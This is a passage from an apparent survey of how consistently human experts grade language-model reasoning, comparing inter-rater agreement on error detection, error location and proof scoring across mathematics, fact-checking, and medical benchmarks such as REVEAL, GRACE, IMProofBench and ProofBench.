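The best evidence so far on experts who work independently comes from *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a large training set from university textbooks and used an automated grader to test the models trained on it. To check the grader, they had people label 600 solutions to textbook problems, 100 from each of six branches of mathematics, including topology and probability. Most of the problems asked for a proof.

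The annotators had doctorates in mathematics or comparable qualifications. They saw a reference solution, but not which model had written the solution they were grading or how the automated grader had judged it. They could accept a solution as fully correct, accept it with a harmless flaw such as a typing error, reject it for a substantive error, or call it impossible to judge. If they rejected it, they recorded the first substantive error. A second annotator independently labelled 180 of the solutions. The published agreement describes the two sets of labels before a third annotator settled disagreements.

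The two annotators agreed on whether to accept a solution 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.771. About half of the solutions were acceptable, so class imbalance did little to distort the percent agreement. When both annotators rejected a solution, they named the same step as the first error 52.8% of the time, and the same or a neighbouring step 76.9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the exact step is wide, from 43% to 62%, because there must have been fewer than 100 such solutions.

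These results suggest that people can sort proofs into sound and unsound fairly consistently. Two specialists with a reference solution reached the same verdict on university mathematics nine times out of ten, with no discussion and no cases discarded. But they disagreed about where the first error was almost as often as they agreed.

### Whether, where and what kind

Three comparisons measure both the presence and the location of an error, and *AudioProcessBench* adds one for location and type:

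| Comparison | Is there an error? | Exact first error | Within one step | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, two experts | 89.4% | 52.8% | 76.9% | – |
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot with six annotators | 85.9% | 43.4% | 64.3% | rating dropped |
| Yeadon and colleagues, physicists and models | 79.3% | 51.4% | – | – |
| *AudioProcessBench*, two people, easy traces | – | over 95% | – | over 85% |

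Chance agreement explains part of the drop from the first column to the second, and the comparison between physicists and models allows a rough correction. If both found errors in about 45% of the solutions, the rate in the final labels, they would agree by chance about half the time on whether a solution contains an error. The 79.3% agreement then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58. The same correction turns the 51.4% agreement on the exact step into a kappa of about 0.43, so a smaller drop remains.

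Counting neighbouring steps as a match has the opposite problem. It improves the figures partly by making lucky matches more common. In solutions as long as those in the main physics study, a random guess would land within one step of the other person's choice up to 40% of the time. When Yeadon and colleagues tested how well models find errors, allowing this margin raised the models' hit rate by 11 percentage points, but it raised the rate for random guesses by 14.

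Some near misses are still genuine agreements about the mistake. Take an invented problem: a square has a perimeter of 20, so what is its area? A model writes:

1. We can find the side from the formula s².
2. So s² = 20, and the side is about 4.47.

Two graders can find the same mistake and still count as disagreeing because they mark different steps. For example, one might mark step 1 because the plan is wrong, while the other marks step 2 because it contains the first false equation. Yeadon and colleagues remark that two adjacent steps could often both be defended as the first error. About half of the disagreements over location in Fang and colleagues' data were between neighbouring steps, compared with a little over a third in the physics pilot.

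The other disagreements are more serious. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) gives an example, although it compares a model with a human label rather than two people. In step 2, a solution about the days of a month calculates that 30 − 24 = 6 days are left, and the annotator marked this as the first error. The model chose a later error in step 5, where the solution adds three good days although only two of the next three days are good. In another example, the model described the same mistake as the annotator, about the sign of the cosine in the fourth quadrant, but gave the wrong step number.

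Clear rules can prevent some of this. In the main physics study, the annotators had a worked example in which a body falls from a height of R, but the solution uses 2R from step 2 onward. A separate mistake in step 7 determines the final answer. The first error is in step 2, but without the example, a physicist looking for where the solution went wrong could reasonably have chosen step 7.

The high agreement in two studies mentioned earlier was reached under easier conditions. Uesato and colleagues' raters, who agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, were grading short solutions to grade-school problems. The agreement of about 91% in *PHANTOM RECALL* was on step labels in logic puzzles and was not corrected for chance. Labels of where an error occurs can evidently be reliable when solutions are short and mistakes are obvious, but they have not been reliable on university and competition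 problems.

How much the exact location of an error matters depends on what the labels are for. Someone who only wants to discard bad solutions can ignore it. Location matters more when training a process reward model, because a label one step too early teaches the model that a sound step is wrong. A student may not mind whether the teacher marks step 4 or step 5, as long as the explanation is right. Sun and colleagues ask annotators for the reason as well as the step, which would let a researcher separate disagreements about what the mistake is from disagreements about where it occurs.

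There is much less evidence on how well annotators agree about the type of error. Of these studies, only *AudioProcessBench* reports agreement on both location and type, and its traces were easy. Zheng and colleagues did not ask for types because they considered sorting the errors into categories intractable. Fang and colleagues' annotators chose from eight categories, but the published agreement figures cover only the verdict and the step. Some of those categories overlap, so two experts who both understand a mistake could still classify it differently. For example, if a proof applies a theorem without checking its conditions, the error could be a "missing hypothesis" or "theorem misuse".

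Lopsided categories also make it hard to test whether people can tell one kind of error from another. In LSR-BEN, between 81% and 95% of the errors in each of the five kinds of logic problem are "logical errors", so an annotator who always chose that label would usually be right. Errors in the science problems are spread more evenly. In chemistry, for instance, 46.5% are computational, 28.6% logical and 13.0% due to false background knowledge. A fairer test would have experts label science errors independently and would report how much they agreed before any discussion.

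## How reliably do people judge steps that rest on facts and documents?

Disagreements about factual steps are harder to settle than disagreements about algebra, which raters can work out again together. This is true even when the raters have a source to check. Suppose a model writes "Maradona is a soccer player" and the source calls him a former professional footballer. Some raters will accept the present tense, since people often use it to describe what a retired person is best known for. Others will mark the step as inaccurate.

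Raters also have to decide what counts as support. For example, a passage might list features that distinguish mammals from birds without stating that the two are different classes of animal. Raters may not know which background knowledge they can add, such as the fact that a civil war takes place within one country. They also have to decide how closely a claim must match its source, for example whether "around 7.5 billion people" is close enough to 7.55 billion.

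These examples come from disagreements among the raters of REVEAL, a dataset of graded reasoning traces from *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024).

### Four questions about each step

Three language models, all now several years old, wrote the traces in REVEAL. The questions come from four collections. One has yes-or-no questions that call for general knowledge, another has questions that link two facts, and another asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The last asks for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Every sentence of a trace is a step, and raters answer up to four questions about it:

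1. Is the step relevant to the question? An irrelevant step does not make the trace wrong.
2. Does the step bring in a fact that needs a source, draw an inference, or do both?
3. If it brings in a fact, does the source support it? Raters compare the step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs, which a search program found after the model had answered. The labels are fully supported, partially supported, contradicted and unsupported.
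4. If it draws an inference, does the inference follow from the question and the previous steps? After one invalid inference, the validity of later ones is undefined.

Jacovi and colleagues split this work into two tasks. In one, raters read the whole trace and judge relevance, step type and logic. In the other, they check the factual steps one at a time against the paragraphs. The researchers found that the tasks require different kinds of thinking, which can interfere with each other. A rater checking support reads a paragraph closely and ignores everything else, while checking logic requires thinking about the whole argument and what might be missing from it. Some raters did only one of the tasks, depending on feedback in the pilot rounds.

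The split works because raters doing one task assume that everything the other task covers is fine. In one example, the question is whether California or Texas has the bigger population. The model writes that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is about 10 million too high, so the first step should fail on support if the search finds a paragraph with the right number. But 39.53 is more than 39.24, so the comparison passes on logic even though its conclusion is false. A rater who could only mark steps "correct" or "wrong" would have to decide whether to mark the comparison wrong because of the earlier error.

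Thirteen people, selected and trained in three pilot rounds, did most of the rating. Five of them labelled each item in each task and wrote a reason for every label. The researchers supplied about 5% of the labels themselves to fill gaps. Each rater spent five to ten minutes on a step.

Despite this effort, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.49 for support and 0.46 for logic. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 224 of 1,226 traces (18%) as indecisive because each had at least one step on which fewer than three raters chose the same label.

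That rule is stricter for support than for logic. Raters can only label an inference correct or incorrect, so if all five give a verdict, one label gets at least three votes. A logical step could be indecisive only if some verdicts were missing, presumably because some raters considered the step irrelevant or thought it merely stated a fact. Since a 3–2 split on logic counts as agreement, the 18% understates how often the raters differed.

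### What the raters disagreed about

The researchers then examined 199 indecisive steps on support and 52 on logic, along with the raters' written reasons, and noted what might have caused each disagreement. A step could have several causes. The most common were:

| Likely cause | Support | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Only some raters applied background knowledge or an obvious inference | 26% | 15% |
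| The boundary between labels was unclear | 24% | – |
| The step needed specialised knowledge | 13% | 8% |
| The step gave a rough figure without a word such as "about" | 13% | – |
| The step was unclear about what it referred to | 13% | 31% |
| The step picked one value from a range in the source | 10% | – |
| The step and the source used different time frames | 10% | 2% |
| A calculation or unit conversion was hard to verify | – | 42% |
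| An earlier inference was invalid | under 1% | 29% |
| Raters disagreed about relevance | – | 23% |

The most common problem with logic is easy to fix with a calculator. For example, one trace estimates total US salaries by multiplying 63,051 dollars by 123 million workers. A calculator can check that product, so five people don't need to judge it.

The boundary between partial support and no support was unclear. Under the instructions, a step is partially supported if the source backs all the important information in it, and unsupported if some important information is missing, so the label depends on what each rater considers important. Jacovi and colleagues expect that clearer instructions on labels and background knowledge would remove some of these disputes, and that using raters who know the subject would remove others. In *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations,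 non-expert raters agreed with the experts less often than a language model did, which also suggests that subject knowledge matters.

Some disputes would remain however good the instructions were, such as the one over the step "Westworld was directed by Jonathan Nolan." The paragraph was about the television series, whose first episode Nolan directed, but there is also a film called Westworld, and the step could refer to either.

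A step marked unsupported can also be true. The researchers checked 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. For 13 of those, the paragraphs were on the right topic, but the rater would have needed to know something else, such as that ACM stands for Association for Computing Machinery. For another six, including a correct statement of the size of a king-size bed, the search had found the wrong paragraphs. REVEAL's finding that 77% of the decisive traces contain a step without full support therefore partly reflects how well the search program worked, and does not mean that 77% contain a false claim.

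### Grading against a supplied text

*GRACE* avoided the search problem by giving the models the documents along with the question. The models had to reason from those documents alone and cite them at each step. A step passes if each of its claims appears in the documents or follows from them by valid deduction.

Steps cannot rely on background knowledge, even when it is true. One question is about the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters. The model reaches the correct answer, Stockholm Arlanda, but one of its steps states that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. That step fails because this fact, though true, is not in any of the supplied passages.

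*GRACE* requires the same exactness. If a passage says that almost all advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas and a model changes this to "every advance", the step counts as an "overreaching claim", one of eight types of error. For questions about Wikipedia passages, raters choose from four of these types, including contradicting the text and attaching a fact to the wrong person. For logic questions from exams, they choose from the other four, including reversing a condition and breaking a stated rule.

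Kappa was 0.82 on whether a step passes and 0.75 on the type of error, both much higher than the alphas for REVEAL.

Among the traces with at least one failed step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. (Like the 22% in the physics study, this is a share of the flawed traces, not a trace error rate.) The figure is partly due to the rule on outside knowledge. If a model fills a gap in the documents with something true, the step fails but the answer will often be right. Such a failure matters to a lawyer who needs to know what a contract says, but much less to someone who wants to know where to fly.

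### Why did the GRACE raters agree more?

| | REVEAL | *GRACE* |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Four for support, two for logic | Two, plus a type for each error |
| Source | Wikipedia paragraphs found after the model answered | Documents the model had to use |
| Questions | Open-ended, about a quarter of them estimates | Answerable from the documents, no complex arithmetic |
| Raters | Five per step, from a pool of 13 | Two per step, in two fixed pairs |
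| Agreement | Alpha of 0.49 and 0.46 | Kappa of 0.82, and 0.75 for error type |

The difference between alpha and kappa is not the reason, since the two measures usually give similar values.

Having fewer labels probably improved agreement a little. Merging REVEAL's labels for partial support and no support would have removed disputes about the boundary between them, but the researchers attributed only 24% of the indecisive steps on support to those disputes. The logic labels already had only two options, and agreement on them was no better. The *GRACE* raters agreed well on the type of error even though they had four options. Because the REVEAL data include all five raters' labels, anyone could merge the categories and recalculate alpha.

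There is better evidence that supplying a source helps raters agree. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), pairs of experts rated answers to medical questions. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.757 on whether a given passage supported a statement and 0.512 on whether statements were factual. This suggests that people agree more easily on what a text supports than on what is true. But the researchers merged the labels for full and partial support before calculating the 0.757, which may account for part of the difference.

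Raters with a supplied source more likely benefited from having a clear rule for anything missing from the text than from having less to read. The Wikipedia questions in *GRACE* came with a median of 1,562 words of context, while each paragraph in *REVEAL* averaged about 100 words.

The choice of questions must have made a considerable difference. GRACE filtered out 65% of the questions from one logic exam collection and 52% from another, mostly because the answer depended on something outside the passage. It also avoided sources with complex arithmetic, whereas hard calculations contributed to 42% of REVEAL's indecisive steps on logic. REVEAL deliberately included estimation questions that Wikipedia does not cover well. GRACE's raters could also reject a trace as unsuitable before labelling it, which would have removed some of the cases they were likely to disagree about.

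Training is a less convincing explanation because both teams trained their raters, though it may be easier to get two people to apply a rule the same way than 13. The *GRACE* raters also saw the correct answer, which gave both members of a pair the same hint about where a trace had gone wrong.

The mix of good and bad steps also affects these agreement scores, at least for logic. In the traces that Jacovi and colleagues kept for REVEAL, 87.5% of the inferences were valid. If individual raters used the labels in that proportion, an alpha of 0.46 corresponds to raw agreement of about 88%. In *GRACE*, between 29% and 49% of the steps failed, depending on the question source, and a kappa of 0.82 corresponds to raw agreement of about 91%. With 40% of steps failing, REVEAL's raw agreement would have produced an alpha of about 0.75. This probably overstates the effect, because the individual votes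 must have been more evenly split than the final labels. If raters rejected 20% of inferences, raw agreement would be 83%, and the alpha with 40% failing would be 0.64. The mix would then account for about half of the gap between 0.46 and 0.82.

Imbalance explains less of the disagreement about support, since 44% of REVEAL's factual steps were fully supported and 39% were unsupported.

*GRACE* chose test traces on which three language models had disagreed, which should have made it harder for people to agree. Easy cases are therefore a less likely explanation for its high kappa than for the agreement in *AudioProcessBench*. But the models can disagree about a step that a careful person finds straightforward, for example when one mid-sized model misreads a long passage.

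*GRACE* also complicates the case for separate tasks, because its raters judged support and logic together and still agreed well. But they seldom had to deal with both at once. An automated survey found that at least 97% of the errors on the Wikipedia questions were about evidence, and over 98% of those on the exam questions were about logic.

Clear rules on outside knowledge, easier questions and a better balance of labels most likely did more than the move to two labels. This is a judgment, because no one has changed these features one at a time. Having the *GRACE* raters label a few hundred steps from REVEAL under their own rules would help test this.

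### When doctors grade the reasoning

Professionals have long graded each other's reasoning, and doctors have a scale for it. R-IDEA gives up to 10 points to a written assessment of a patient:

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Interpretive summary of the case | 0–4 |
| Differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain it | 0–2 |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 |
| Alternatives considered | 0–2 |

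Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used R-IDEA to grade OpenAI's o1-preview. They took 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, and two experienced internal medicine physicians scored the resulting 80 write-ups. The physicians gave the same score to 79 of them, with a kappa of 0.89. (This was a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.)

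The kappa doesn't show whether graders can tell good reasoning from slightly flawed reasoning, because 78 of the model's 80 write-ups got full marks. It is high only because the physicians also agreed on at least one imperfect write-up. R-IDEA can separate weaker work, since in an earlier study experienced physicians earned full marks on only 28 of 80 write-ups and trainees on 16.

Agreement elsewhere in the study was more mixed. Two physicians agreed on 86% of the model's suggestions for the next diagnostic test, but kappa was only 0.28. Brodeur and colleagues attribute the low kappa to severe imbalance, as nearly all the suggestions were good. Kappa was 0.66 for lists of possible diagnoses, 0.42 for a set of six diagnostic cases and 0.71 for decisions about treatment and further care.

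In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd criticizes the scoring rules for those treatment decisions, writing that they add up points for 22 items and take nothing off for wrong or unnecessary tests. A model that lists everything can therefore outscore a doctor who gives a short, well-judged answer. Two graders will often agree on whether an item is in the text, but that does not make the total a good measure of reasoning.

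A model can also earn high R-IDEA scores and still misdiagnose many cases. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) applies an adapted version of R-IDEA to the full traces of 17 models. The mean score was 8.22, and 91% of the scores were at least 6, a threshold earlier work proposed for high-quality reasoning. Models with higher scores tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.56), but GPT-OSS 120B scored 8.90 and got only 56.4% of the cases right, below the median.

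*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* reports the strongest agreement among clinical experts. Two experts each gave 360 responses from six models a score out of 24. Their intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses and not from the raters, was 0.97. They gave identical scores to 235 responses and mostly differed by one or two points on the rest. The result is impressive, but the correlation tends to be higher when responses vary widely in quality, because raters can easily agree that a good response is better than a terrible one. The six models ranged from GPT-5 to much weaker ones.

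All of these scores apply to whole responses. In *MedPRMBench*, the largest medical study of individual steps, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models plant errors in sound clinical reasoning and asked 86 hospital physicians in China to check the results. In one trace, the planted error is an invented blood test result in step 5. Steps 8 and 9 rely on it, but the trace still ends in the correct diagnosis, a type of tumour.

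Different physicians independently reviewed the same 1,000 traces, which contained 5,763 steps. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.69. This agreement is respectable, but it is probably higher than it would have been with unlabelled traces, because each physician saw the same proposed labels and could accept them.

Physicians who judge only answers do not agree much better. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct. Pairs of them agreed 84% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. Agreement on the questions' difficulty was far lower, with an alpha of 0.21.

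Law has less evidence, since the legal study with an average kappa of 0.819 measured agreement on only ten reasoning chains.

### One label or all of them?

Most teams resolve disagreements between graders into a single label. In *GRACE* and in the R-IDEA study, another person made the final decision. The main argument for a single label is that scoring an automated grader requires an answer key. Many disagreements also come from mistakes, such as overlooking a sentence, and there is no reason to preserve those.

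Jacovi and colleagues instead published all five labels for every item, with the written reasons and an anonymous code for each rater. They assigned a single label only where at least three raters agreed. They released the indecisive traces separately, because they consider them valuable examples of borderline cases, and tested automated graders only on the decisive ones.

The case for keeping every label is strongest when a question has no agreed answer. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, physicians agreed with each other only 55.9% of the time. A senior physician could choose an official answer to each question, but those answers would mostly reflect that physician's own ethics.

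Low agreement alone does not show that a question is open, though. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three risk classes set by a European guideline. Their agreement with the adjudicated answers ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.15 to 0.93. The guideline is supposed to determine the class, so error probably explains much of this spread. A single official label makes sense here, but that label alone does not show how many clinicians missed it.

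Split votes can also arise by chance. Suppose that every step has one right answer out of two and that each of five raters independently gets it right 80% of the time. About 26% of the steps would still split 3–2, though none of them is ambiguous, and the majority would be wrong on a fifth of those. Someone has to read the raters' reasons to tell whether a step is ambiguous. The step has a right answer if the two dissenters missed a sentence in the source, but it may not have one if they took "Westworld" to mean the film.

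By this test, most of the indecisive steps in REVEAL do not raise open questions. Arithmetic has right answers, and experts can settle questions that need specialised knowledge. A rule could settle disputes about rounding, tense and partial support, but another team could reasonably choose the opposite rule, so the label in those cases should come with the rule that produced it.

Some medical questions have several acceptable answers. For some early cancers, for example, guidelines support either surgery or targeted radiotherapy. In MedPRMBench, Zheng and colleagues accept correct steps towards either treatment and mark a step wrong if it dismisses a reasonable alternative. This is better than recording a split vote between surgeons and radiotherapists, since neither group has found a mistake.

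Some studies settle disputes in intermediate ways. The study of 360 diagnostic responses sent only the 18 largest disagreements to a third expert and averaged the other scores. This saves expert time, but averaging suits a 24-point scale better than a choice between "supported" and "unsupported". MedPRMBench kept a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models agreed with it, which removed 1,600 of 14,982 candidates. Some of the removed corrections may have been right, and those would have been especially useful for testing models because models had missed them.

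A team that keeps all the votes should also record who cast them. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation*, junior physicians rated the authenticity of Grok-3's reasoning higher than more experienced colleagues did, but the other three models showed no such pattern. Averaging the ratings would hide this difference, and the result of a majority vote would depend on how many juniors took part.

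Keeping every vote cannot recover disagreements that the instructions prevented. Both raters of a *GRACE* step follow the rule against outside knowledge, so both should fail the true remark about Bromma. The error type does not separate such remarks from invented facts, because "groundedness violation" covers both. Someone who wanted to allow common knowledge would have to check the written explanations or grade those steps again.

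## How consistently do experts grade whole proofs, and do marking schemes help?

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so graders have to judge the reasoning. They also have to combine their judgments of many steps into a single verdict or score. Mathematicians have long done this for students' homework and for papers submitted to journals, and researchers have studied how much these graders agree.

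### Do mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof?

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while judging four short attempted proofs, supposedly by students, that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. All eight agreed about two of the arguments, and one or two dissented on each of the others. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave the same four arguments and two others to 12 mathematicians. All 12 rejected the three with clear mistakes. They split on the other three, with seven accepting one, six another and five the last.

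Two mathematicians picked at random would have agreed 46% of the time on those three arguments and 73% of the time on all six. Krippendorff's alpha for all six is about 0.30.

The argument that only five accepted goes straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. This step is valid because a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the argument leaves that fact out. A reader who fills it in will find nothing wrong, while a stricter reader will object that the missing fact is the whole difficulty. With 4 in place of 3, the same lines would "prove" that 4 divides 6, since 4 divides 6² = 36.

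Inglis and Alcock consider two explanations for such splits. Some mathematicians may have overlooked a problem that others noticed, or they may have noticed it and not minded. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, ran a larger study that helps distinguish the two. They asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one proof in undergraduate calculus. Opinion was again substantially divided, with applied mathematicians more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection raised by other mathematicians, and most did not change their minds. Some may have been reluctant to back down, but different standards explain the result much better than overlooked problems do.

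In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) had 94 mathematicians judge five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid, but the mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, which they themselves regarded as unusual. Agreement figures therefore depend heavily on which proofs are chosen. Greiffenhagen found from 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals that disagreements can also arise in peer review about whether a paper's argument has substantial gaps, and so whether it is a proof at all.

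Mathematicians' tolerance for gaps also depends on who they think wrote the proof. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, showed nine mathematicians three proofs with small omissions, such as an undefined variable. When the mathematicians believed that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, they generally thought them good. Some liked the gaps because students would have to think about them. When they heard that a student had written the same text, they became more critical. One would have accepted an omission from a real analysis student, but not from a student on an introductory proof course.

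All nine saw the colleague's version first, and the researchers then asked them directly whether the new author changed their view, which may have encouraged them to find a difference. But Weber also found that mathematicians read proofs differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written them.

Unless the instructions specify whether to grade a language model's proof as a student's or a colleague's, one grader may fill in its gaps while another deducts marks for them, and both would be following normal practice.

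### How many points does a fault cost?

Graders who agree that a proof has a fault can still disagree about how serious it is. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (Moore, 2016), four professors scored seven student proofs out of 10. On five of the proofs, the highest and lowest scores were at least 3 points apart, though the range across four graders is naturally wider than the typical gap between two. The professors largely agreed on what makes a good proof. They all put logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding first, and gave little weight to notation, layout and grammar. But they had to judge how serious each error was and what misunderstanding had caused it.

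*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely pairs of graders agreed. Three experienced students wrote 65 solutions to first-year exercises from Imperial College London, some with deliberate mistakes. One person graded all of them from 0 to 5, and two others independently graded half each. The two scores matched for 32.3% of the solutions and were within one point for 72.3%, compared with 17% and 44% if both graders had picked scores at random. The correlation between the scores was 0.49.

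Gohr and colleagues used the same marking scheme for every problem. In its final wording, a solution with "minor mistakes" gets 4, and a correct approach with "significant errors or gaps" gets 3. The grader has to decide whether an omission is minor or significant, which is the judgment Moore's professors disagreed about. An earlier version was vaguer, with overlapping criteria for neighbouring scores. Gohr and colleagues say their result is roughly what one would expect from Moore's study, and they connect the disagreement with the lack of detailed rubrics.

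### Research mathematicians grading models

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 77 questions at or near the level of mathematical research. The models can search the literature and run calculations before they submit a proof. The mathematician who wrote the question grades the answers without knowing which model produced which. The score is 0 for no progress, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress and 3 for a complete solution. Graders also give eight yes-or-no labels, four for kinds of error and four for achievements.

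To test the grading, several people independently graded answers to 43 of the questions, which produced 144 paired judgments. The two scores were identical in 56.2% of the pairs and within one point in 89.6%. Schmitt and colleagues describe this as high agreement, at about 90%. That is generous, because one point is a third of the scale, and random scores would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time.

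The one-point disagreements, about 48 of the 144 pairs, matter because a disagreement between 2 and 3 changes the share of complete solutions, which is the benchmark's main result. That share was 49% for GPT-5.4, the best model tested. One problem required a closed formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind. Grok-4 submitted a formula that still contained a long sum, with only a brief sketch of the reasoning, and scored 2. Another mathematician could plausibly have given it a 3 because the formula works, or a 1 because there is hardly any proof.

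Agreement on the labels varied widely:

| Achievement | Agreement | Kind of error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% | Invented facts or references | 74.4% |
| Understanding of the problem | 81.5% | Conceptual error | 74.0% |
| Useful progress | 75.9% | Mistake in a calculation | 70.4% |
| Insight | 68.9% | Incorrect logic | 66.7% |

The lowest figure is for the label that says most about whether the argument is sound. Two graders agreed on it two-thirds of the time, but how good that is depends on how often they used the label. If both used it at the same rate, the possibilities include the following:

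| How often each grader marks "incorrect logic" | Chance agreement | Kappa | Share of one grader's marks that the other also made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 40% | 52% | 0.31 | 58% |
| 20% | 68% | −0.04 | 17% |

The graders agree noticeably more than chance in the first case, but only about as much as chance would produce in the last. Graders found logical errors in 40% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6, which was particularly weak in this respect, so the rate for recent models is probably below 50%. But the answers in the reliability test may have come from a different mix of models, so the kappa could be anywhere from about zero to a third.

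Some of these disagreements may only be about how to classify a mistake. If a model misunderstands a definition and draws a false conclusion from it, one grader might mark a conceptual error and another incorrect logic. Other disagreements were about whether there was a mistake at all. Schmitt and colleagues examined the discrepancies and found that the second grader sometimes marked a correct solution wrong because the grader did not know that a result cited by the model existed and applied.

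Schmitt and colleagues expect this to happen much less in the benchmark itself, because a question's author knows its literature better than a second grader does. That seems right, so the 56.2% probably understates how well two equally qualified specialists would agree. The test also gives little evidence of how consistently question authors grade. A fair test would need second graders who know the literature as well as the author does, and there may be only a handful of them.

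Schmitt and colleagues observe that models often justify the one false step in a proof with a phrase such as "well-known result". A grader who doesn't know the area may reject a real theorem or accept an invented one unless they look it up.

### A verdict, a few levels or seven points?

Research teams have graded proofs in several formats. The simplest is a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", which *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used for 5,062 proofs by six models, mostly of competition problems. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a dataset of 435 competition proofs scored from 0 to 7, with a separate marking scheme for each of 145 problems. IMProofBench used four levels.

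| | Open Proof Corpus | IMProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | Correct or incorrect | 0–3 | 0–7, with a scheme for each problem |
| Graders | 13 former olympiad contestants or national finalists | The author of each question | Five people with olympiad or similar experience |
| Graded more than once | About 10% of proofs | Answers to 43 questions | 41% of proofs |
| Same grade | 90.4% | 56.2% | – |
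| Within one point | – | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Within one point if scores were random | – | 62.5% | 34.4% |
| Disputes | A coordinator reviewed them | The author's grade counts | The graders discussed them |

Agreement between judges was high for the Open Proof Corpus, at 90.4%. This is close to the 89.4% that Fang and colleagues found between two experts giving verdicts about textbook problems. The Open Proof Corpus judges passed about 43% of the proofs, so they would agree about 51% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.80.

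Dekoninck and colleagues use the 90.4% to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

This gives p of about 5%. Only one judge graded each proof in about nine-tenths of the corpus, so about 230 of those labels would be wrong. The true number is probably higher, because judges tend to miss the same subtle errors. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a list of possible problems generated by the language model o4-mini. Dekoninck and colleagues checked that the lists did not make the judges agree more with o4-mini's own verdicts. But two judges who read the same list could still become more likely to agree with each other.

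Most of the disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus came from errors that one judge had overlooked, while Inglis and colleagues' results pointed to different standards. Part of the explanation is probably that Dekoninck and colleagues wrote down which omissions were acceptable. They worked out the rules with the judges and revised them after a pilot of about 300 proofs, of which they had about 35% graded twice. With a shared rule for gaps, what remains is mostly oversight. The judges could also decline to grade a proof that they found too convoluted, which must have removed some disputes. (The coordinator decided what counted as an overlooked error, and the judge in question might have called some of them acceptable gaps.)

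A pass-or-fail verdict cannot distinguish a nearly complete proof from a worthless one. This distinction matters for training models that rarely finish a proof, or for measuring their progress, but not for someone who only wants to use correct proofs. ProofBench's scores make this distinction, and 87.5% of them were within one point, on a scale with twice as many levels as IMProofBench's.

The comparison with random scores makes agreement on ProofBench look more impressive than it is, however, because the scores were mostly low. Average scores ranged from 1.26 to 3.09 depending on the competition, and graders can easily agree that a hopeless attempt deserves 0 or 1. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) calculated that, on a similar collection of competition proofs, a grader who gave every proof the most common score would have been within one point of the human grade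 56% of the time. ProofBench's 87.5% is well above that, but the gap is much smaller than the gap between 87.5% and the 34.4% for random scores. Ma and colleagues' graders had also gone through a calibration phase, in which they aligned their judgments and agreed on rules for edge cases.

For their own collection of 90 solutions, Mahdavi and colleagues chose four levels because they expected people to be less consistent on a scale from 0 to 7, and slower. They define each level in general terms and relate it to olympiad scores:

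| Level | Meaning | Olympiad score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing useful beyond obvious facts | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | A few non-trivial facts, but no coherent proof | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | Almost correct, with one non-trivial part missing | 4 or 5 |
| 4 | Correct | – |

Merging scores removes only some disagreements. Two graders who give 2 and 3 out of 7 now agree, but two who give 3 and 4 still don't, and their difference grows from a seventh of the scale to a third. If level 4 covers scores of 6 and 7, four of the seven possible one-point disagreements disappear and three remain. The table also has no obvious place for a proof with a small gap that would score 6 out of 7, because it is not quite correct but isn't missing a non-trivial part either.

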